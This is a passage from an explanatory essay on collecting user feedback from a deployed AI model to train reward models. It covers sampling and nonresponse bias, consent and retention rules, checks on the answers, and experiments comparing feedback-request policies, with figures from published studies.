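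A limit on how often users are asked can depend on whether they answer. By default, the survey company Wootric waits 90 days before asking again if someone answers but only 30 if they decline, according to Bhatt in *What is Wootric's standard NPS sampling strategy?*. If half of users always answer and half always decline, the decliners receive three times as many requests, so the measured response rate is 25% instead of 50%.

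### Opt-outs and answers that can't be used for training

People who turn off feedback requests have zero probability of being asked, and they may turn them off because they are unhappy. Suppose 80% of users are consistently satisfied and the rest are consistently dissatisfied, and each request leads 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones to opt out. After ten rounds of requests, 86% of the remaining users are satisfied, although the assistant hasn't changed.

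The developer should record what share of conversations comes from people who have opted out of feedback requests. If they account for 10% of conversations and 80% of the rest go well, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. Asking these people anyway would narrow the range but break the developer's promise not to ask them.

Users may be willing to give feedback without permitting the developer to train on it. For Claude Code, consumers can choose whether Anthropic trains models on their data, while Anthropic does not train on business customers' data unless they choose to provide it. Under rules like these, a developer may have business users' answers but not be allowed to train a reward model on them. Suppose business users have 40% of conversations and prefer terse replies 70% of the time, while consumers prefer them 40% of the time. Overall, terse replies win 52% of comparisons.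 A reward model trained only on consumers' answers learns that terse replies lose, and weighting those answers differently can't supply the missing ones from business users. If the terms allow evaluation, the developer can at least test the model on business users' answers and find the error.

Retention rules also change the sample over time. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years if a consumer allows training and 30 days if not. A developer who builds a test set under such rules and reuses it two months later will have lost the conversations of everyone who didn't allow training. Drawing a fresh random sample for each test avoids this.

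The developer should tell users what their feedback is for and let them agree to evaluation without agreeing to training. If users must accept both or neither, some who object only to training will decline both, and the developer will lose their feedback for evaluation.

### Checking the answers

The first check compares triggered and random answers from the same kind of conversation. In a month, the trigger collects about 30,000 answers from flagged conversations and the random slice about 1,500. After weighting, both should show about 42% satisfaction, with a gap of no more than 2.6 points. A larger gap suggests that the two kinds of request appear at different moments or that the logged probabilities are wrong, perhaps because someone added a limit without recording it. Agreement doesn't rule out nonresponse bias, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to answer both kinds of request.

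The developer should also plot response rates by topic and by the reward model's predicted satisfaction. At LinkedIn, 0.96% of active job seekers in the US answered a survey about how willing they were to recommend the product, compared with 0.16% of other members. The two groups' scores differed by 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Weighting the answers by job-seeking status and level of activity lowered the US score by 6.5 points. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained. Similar response rates across the plot would be mildly reassuring, but satisfied and dissatisfied users could still respond at different rates within each topic. The follow-up of randomly chosen silent users described earlier is the only check here that tests for this directly, so the developer should repeat it every few months.

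New releases need special attention because they can change nonresponse bias. Müller and Sedley argue that this bias matters less when comparing two periods or two versions, as long as it is the same in both. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated a randomised test of two versions that users liked equally. Because 15% of one group and 9% of the other answered, and answering was related to opinion, the version with the higher response rate appeared 7 points better.

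Statistical corrections didn't reliably remove this false difference. Inverse probability weighting left 5.7 points of it, even when the researchers supplied every variable that affected both opinion and response. A regression on the same variables removed almost all of the bias, though individual estimates varied widely. When the regression used only rough stand-ins for those variables, it left 3 points.

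A sudden change in response rates after a release is a reason to distrust the satisfaction figure. The developer can keep a random tenth of users on the old version for a few weeks, so that news and holidays affect both groups alike. It can also follow up with users in each group who don't respond. The comparison should last long enough for people to get used to the change, since Google has repeatedly seen satisfaction drop after a redesign and then recover.

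### Comparing two policies

These checks can reveal faulty data, but they don't show whether the trigger is worth having. For that, the developer can run an experiment:

1. Assign 40% of users at random to the mixed policy, 40% to a policy that asks in a flat 1% of conversations, and 20% to a test group that receives only random requests.
2. Give everyone the same assistant for a month, so that only the requests differ.
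3. Train a reward model on each policy's answers, using the same method and several training runs.
4. Measure how often each model correctly predicts the test group's answers.

The first two groups should receive the same number of requests, about 120,000 each in a month, even if they return different numbers of answers. If 20% of people answer random requests but only 15% answer those about flagged conversations, the flat policy would yield 24,000 answers and the mixed one about 21,000. Sending the mixed group extra requests to make up the difference would hide this drawback of its policy.

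At a 0.5% asking rate, the test group supplies about 6,000 answers. Using the same answers for both models makes the comparison more precise. If both models are right about 70% of the time and exactly one is right on 10% of the answers, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if each model had a separate set of 6,000 answers. Using the same answers also prevents the models from differing merely because different people answered.

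The developer should decide before the test which results would count against the mixed policy. A tie should count against it, because the flat policy is simpler and leaves less room for mistakes in the log. A gain on flagged conversations should also count against it if accuracy falls too much elsewhere. If the mixed policy's model is 6 points more accurate on the flagged 5% of conversations but 1.5 points less accurate on the rest, it is about 1.1 points less accurate overall. A developer might accept that if the flagged conversations are mostly about medication, but should say so before seeing the result. More opt-outs, or a falling response rate among speakers of one language, would also be reasons to drop the trigger.

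A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant, as the experiments with uncertain pairs showed, so the developer should train an assistant with each reward model and test both assistants on new users. Meta typically gives each version 10% of its traffic for a week. Even then, a reward model could do better in the test by predicting the tastes of people who answer immediately, so some of the test answers should come from users who were silent at first, and some from people who have learned how the advice turned out.

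No published field experiment appears to have randomised users between two asking policies and compared the resulting reward models. The hotel study randomised requests but did not train a model on the reviews. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) randomised whether a European travel site asked customers for a review one, two, five or nine days after their trip. Comparing people the same number of days after returning, they found 10% fewer extreme reviews among those who had already received the request. Their explanation is that people with middling experiences lose interest in reviewing sooner, and a request brings some of them back.

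An early chatbot study, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), compared two triggers for requesting feedback: when the bot predicts that the user is dissatisfied, and when it is uncertain what to say. It scored each trigger by how well it identified dissatisfied users, which doesn't show which trigger's answers would train a better model.

TikTok has gone furthest in training on solicited answers and testing the result on live users. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys in the video feed that ask whether people liked a video or found it inappropriate. The team trained a model to predict the answers, using inverse probability weighting to allow for differences in response rates, and used the predictions to rank videos. After launch, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The tests compared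 ways of using the answers but did not vary the rule for deciding whom to survey.
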